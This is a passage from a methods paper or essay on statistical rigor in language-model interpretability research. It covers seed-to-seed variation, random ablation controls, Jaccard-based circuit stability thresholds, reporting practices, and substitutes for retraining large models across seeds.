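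Checkpoints are still the right data for studying how models change during training. In the BERT comparison of one and two million steps, each of the five runs is scored at both points, so the analysis has five pairs of scores rather than ten independent scores. A mixed-effects model can extend this to many checkpoints per run, with run as a random effect and training step as a fixed effect.

### Random controls need several seeds too

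To show that a set of attention heads matters, researchers often disable it and compare the effect with that of disabling a random set of the same size. The random set depends on its own sampling seed, and many studies use only one.

Xu disabled the 11 heads in Pythia 1B that most resembled induction heads, and accuracy at continuing repeated sequences fell from 4.05% to 0%. Disabling a random set with the same number of heads in each layer raised accuracy to 36.05%. Xu then drew eight more random sets for this model and for two others of similar size.

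| Model | No heads disabled | First random set | Mean of eight more | Range of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65–28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85–15.60% |

The first random set of heads was typical for OLMo 1B, but for Pythia 1B it gave the highest result of the nine. A researcher with only that Pythia result might have developed a theory of why damaging random heads improves the model's performance on the task. Xu looked for particular heads that could explain the rise and found no consistent explanation.

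Xu concludes that one random set is adequate when its effect is small, and recommends at least five when the effect is large or in an unexpected direction. But one set isn't enough to measure how much random sets vary. Without the highest and lowest, the eight extra sets for Pythia 1B average 5.9%, so the first set could easily have looked unremarkable. It could also have been the one that left 0.65%, which would have suggested that the induction heads were not special. Random controls need no training, so there is little reason to use only a few. Nineteen random sets would be enough for a test at the 5% level, by the same counting as for random copies of a network. With the nine that Xu drew for Pythia 1B, the lowest possible p-value is 0.10.

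Random control heads must also come from the same layer as the heads being tested. In the six-run experiment, disabling the first run's four heads in a second run lowered that run's accuracy from 53% to 25%, and Xu infers that both runs use those heads. But the four heads are in layer 0, and the second run's random control heads came from layers 6 and 7. The control therefore can't rule out that disabling any four heads in layer 0 would have done as much damage, which is a serious possibility because head numbers are arbitrary.

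### A minimum overlap for stable circuits

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the mean Jaccard index between circuits found on resampled data is at least 0.8. A common minimum would stop researchers from choosing a convenient one after seeing their results, but a single number is a poor summary of stability.

A minimum Jaccard index of 0.8 is much harder to reach for some circuit sizes than for others. Two circuits with n edges each that share k of them have an index of k/(2n − k), so they must share at least eight-ninths of their edges to reach 0.8. In circuits with eight edges or fewer, replacing one edge brings the index below 0.8. A circuit with only one edge, like the agreement circuit in GPT-2 small, passes whenever the search finds that edge again.

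A mean can hide a minority of circuits, just as it can hide a minority of runs. Suppose 90 of 100 resampled datasets give circuit A and the other ten give circuit B, which shares no edges with A. About 82% of circuit pairs are then identical, so the mean index is 0.82 and the result counts as stable. A histogram of the pairwise values would show the problem, with about 82% at 1 and the rest at 0.

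The result also depends on the kind of resampling. Méloux and colleagues found much higher overlap with fresh data than with bootstrap samples, so a researcher could come closer to the minimum just by using fresh data. A circuit with interchangeable edges, like those Makou and colleagues found, may also fail the test even though the mechanism is the same each time.

An index below 0.8 is therefore a good reason to check which edges changed and whether the change affects what the circuit does. The 0.8 threshold alone is not enough to accept or reject a circuit. Reporting the share of resamples in which each edge appears would be more useful, because readers could see which parts of the circuit they can rely on.

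### What to report

Most of the evidence a reader needs already exists once the experiment is finished. If the subject-tracking team scores 20 runs on 100 prompts, the complete results are a table of 2,000 numbers. Publishing that table would let anyone calculate the variance components, run the Multi-Bootstrap or look for a second group of runs. A paper itself should contain at least the following:

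- The value for every run, preferably as a dot on the graph. A mean and a standard deviation can be added but can't replace the dots.
- The spread, with a label that says whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error, what it was calculated over, and how many runs and prompts there were.
- Outliers, which should stay in the main results. Researchers who think an outlier is an error can show the results with and without it. They should also check whether it is real. In the gender-bias study, one pretrained BERT looked different from four others, and some of the gap could have come from the classifier trained on top. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 more classifiers on each of the five, and the difference remained.
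- Stability under resampling, including what the researchers resampled and whether they repeated the whole analysis or only its last step. Méloux and colleagues separate variance, which comes from the sample of prompts, from robustness to the analyst's settings, and a paper should report the two separately.
- The score for each prompt, or at least for each template or framing, because an average over prompts can hide cases where the effect is absent.
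- The result for every random control, with the number of seeds and the rule for choosing the random components.

Several of these practices require only space in an appendix. Running the controls with new seeds and drawing new samples of prompts take some computing time but don't require training language models. Only the first item can take a lot of computing time, because a study needs more than one run to report a value for each.

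### What more runs cost, and what can replace them

Pythia's developers estimated the cost of training 25 seeds at about $10 million, or $400,000 a seed. Smaller models are much cheaper. Each of the 25 BERT runs took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips. Sellam and colleagues released all 25, so other researchers can study variation between seeds without paying for training. Public suites like this are the cheapest option for questions that can be studied in small models. For larger models, researchers mostly have to use substitutes for training multiple seeds.

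| Substitute | What varies | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Many seeds of a small model | Starting weights and data order | Whether large models vary as much, or in the same way |
| Many fine-tuning runs of one pretrained model | The order of the fine-tuning data and any newly added weights | Variation that comes from pretraining |
| Resetting some layers of a trained model and training it again | The reset layers and later adjustments to the rest | How the layers that kept their weights would differ under another pretraining seed |

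Researchers can run a proper experiment on seeds with small models, but it isn't clear how the results carry over to larger ones. The evidence doesn't settle whether larger models vary more or less. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the predictions of larger models moved closer together late in training, while Bali and colleagues found a wider gap between stable and unstable layers in deeper models. Xu had six seeds of the 51-million-weight model but only one of each larger model, and left open whether the specific heads would also differ between seeds at larger sizes.

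Repeating only the fine-tuning takes little compute, but it doesn't measure variation from pretraining. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned each of their pretrained models five times, which makes that variation easier to estimate. Two models with the same pretraining seed gave the same answer to 93.6% of ordinary MNLI pairs, compared with 90.1% for models with different pretraining seeds. On the HANS pairs, which expose models that rely on shared words, agreement was 88.3% and 81.9%. Accuracy on those pairs could differ by nearly 20 percentage points depending on the pretraining seed. This supports the guess by McCoy and colleagues that their 100 models would have varied even more if they had repeated the pretraining.

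Resetting layers, as Zhao and colleagues did with Qwen2.5, comes between the two. The reset layers learn again from random weights, but their input comes from lower layers that are already fully trained, which never happens in ordinary pretraining. If the subject-tracking team reset the layers above layer 5, the subject-tracking heads would start from the same trained weights every time. The team would learn how reliably later layers come to use those heads, but not how reliably the heads form.

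A team with one large model can roughly estimate how much its results would vary across seeds by using the spread in a suite of smaller models. Suppose layer 5 accounts for 0.42 of the agreement effect in the large model, and the standard deviation across seeds is about 0.10 at each of three smaller sizes. The difference between two runs would then have a standard deviation of about 0.14, so a second large run could plausibly score anywhere from 0.14 to 0.70. This estimate assumes that the spread is the same at the larger size. The team can make that assumption more credible by showing that the spread is constant across the smaller sizes, but can't confirm it without training the large model again.
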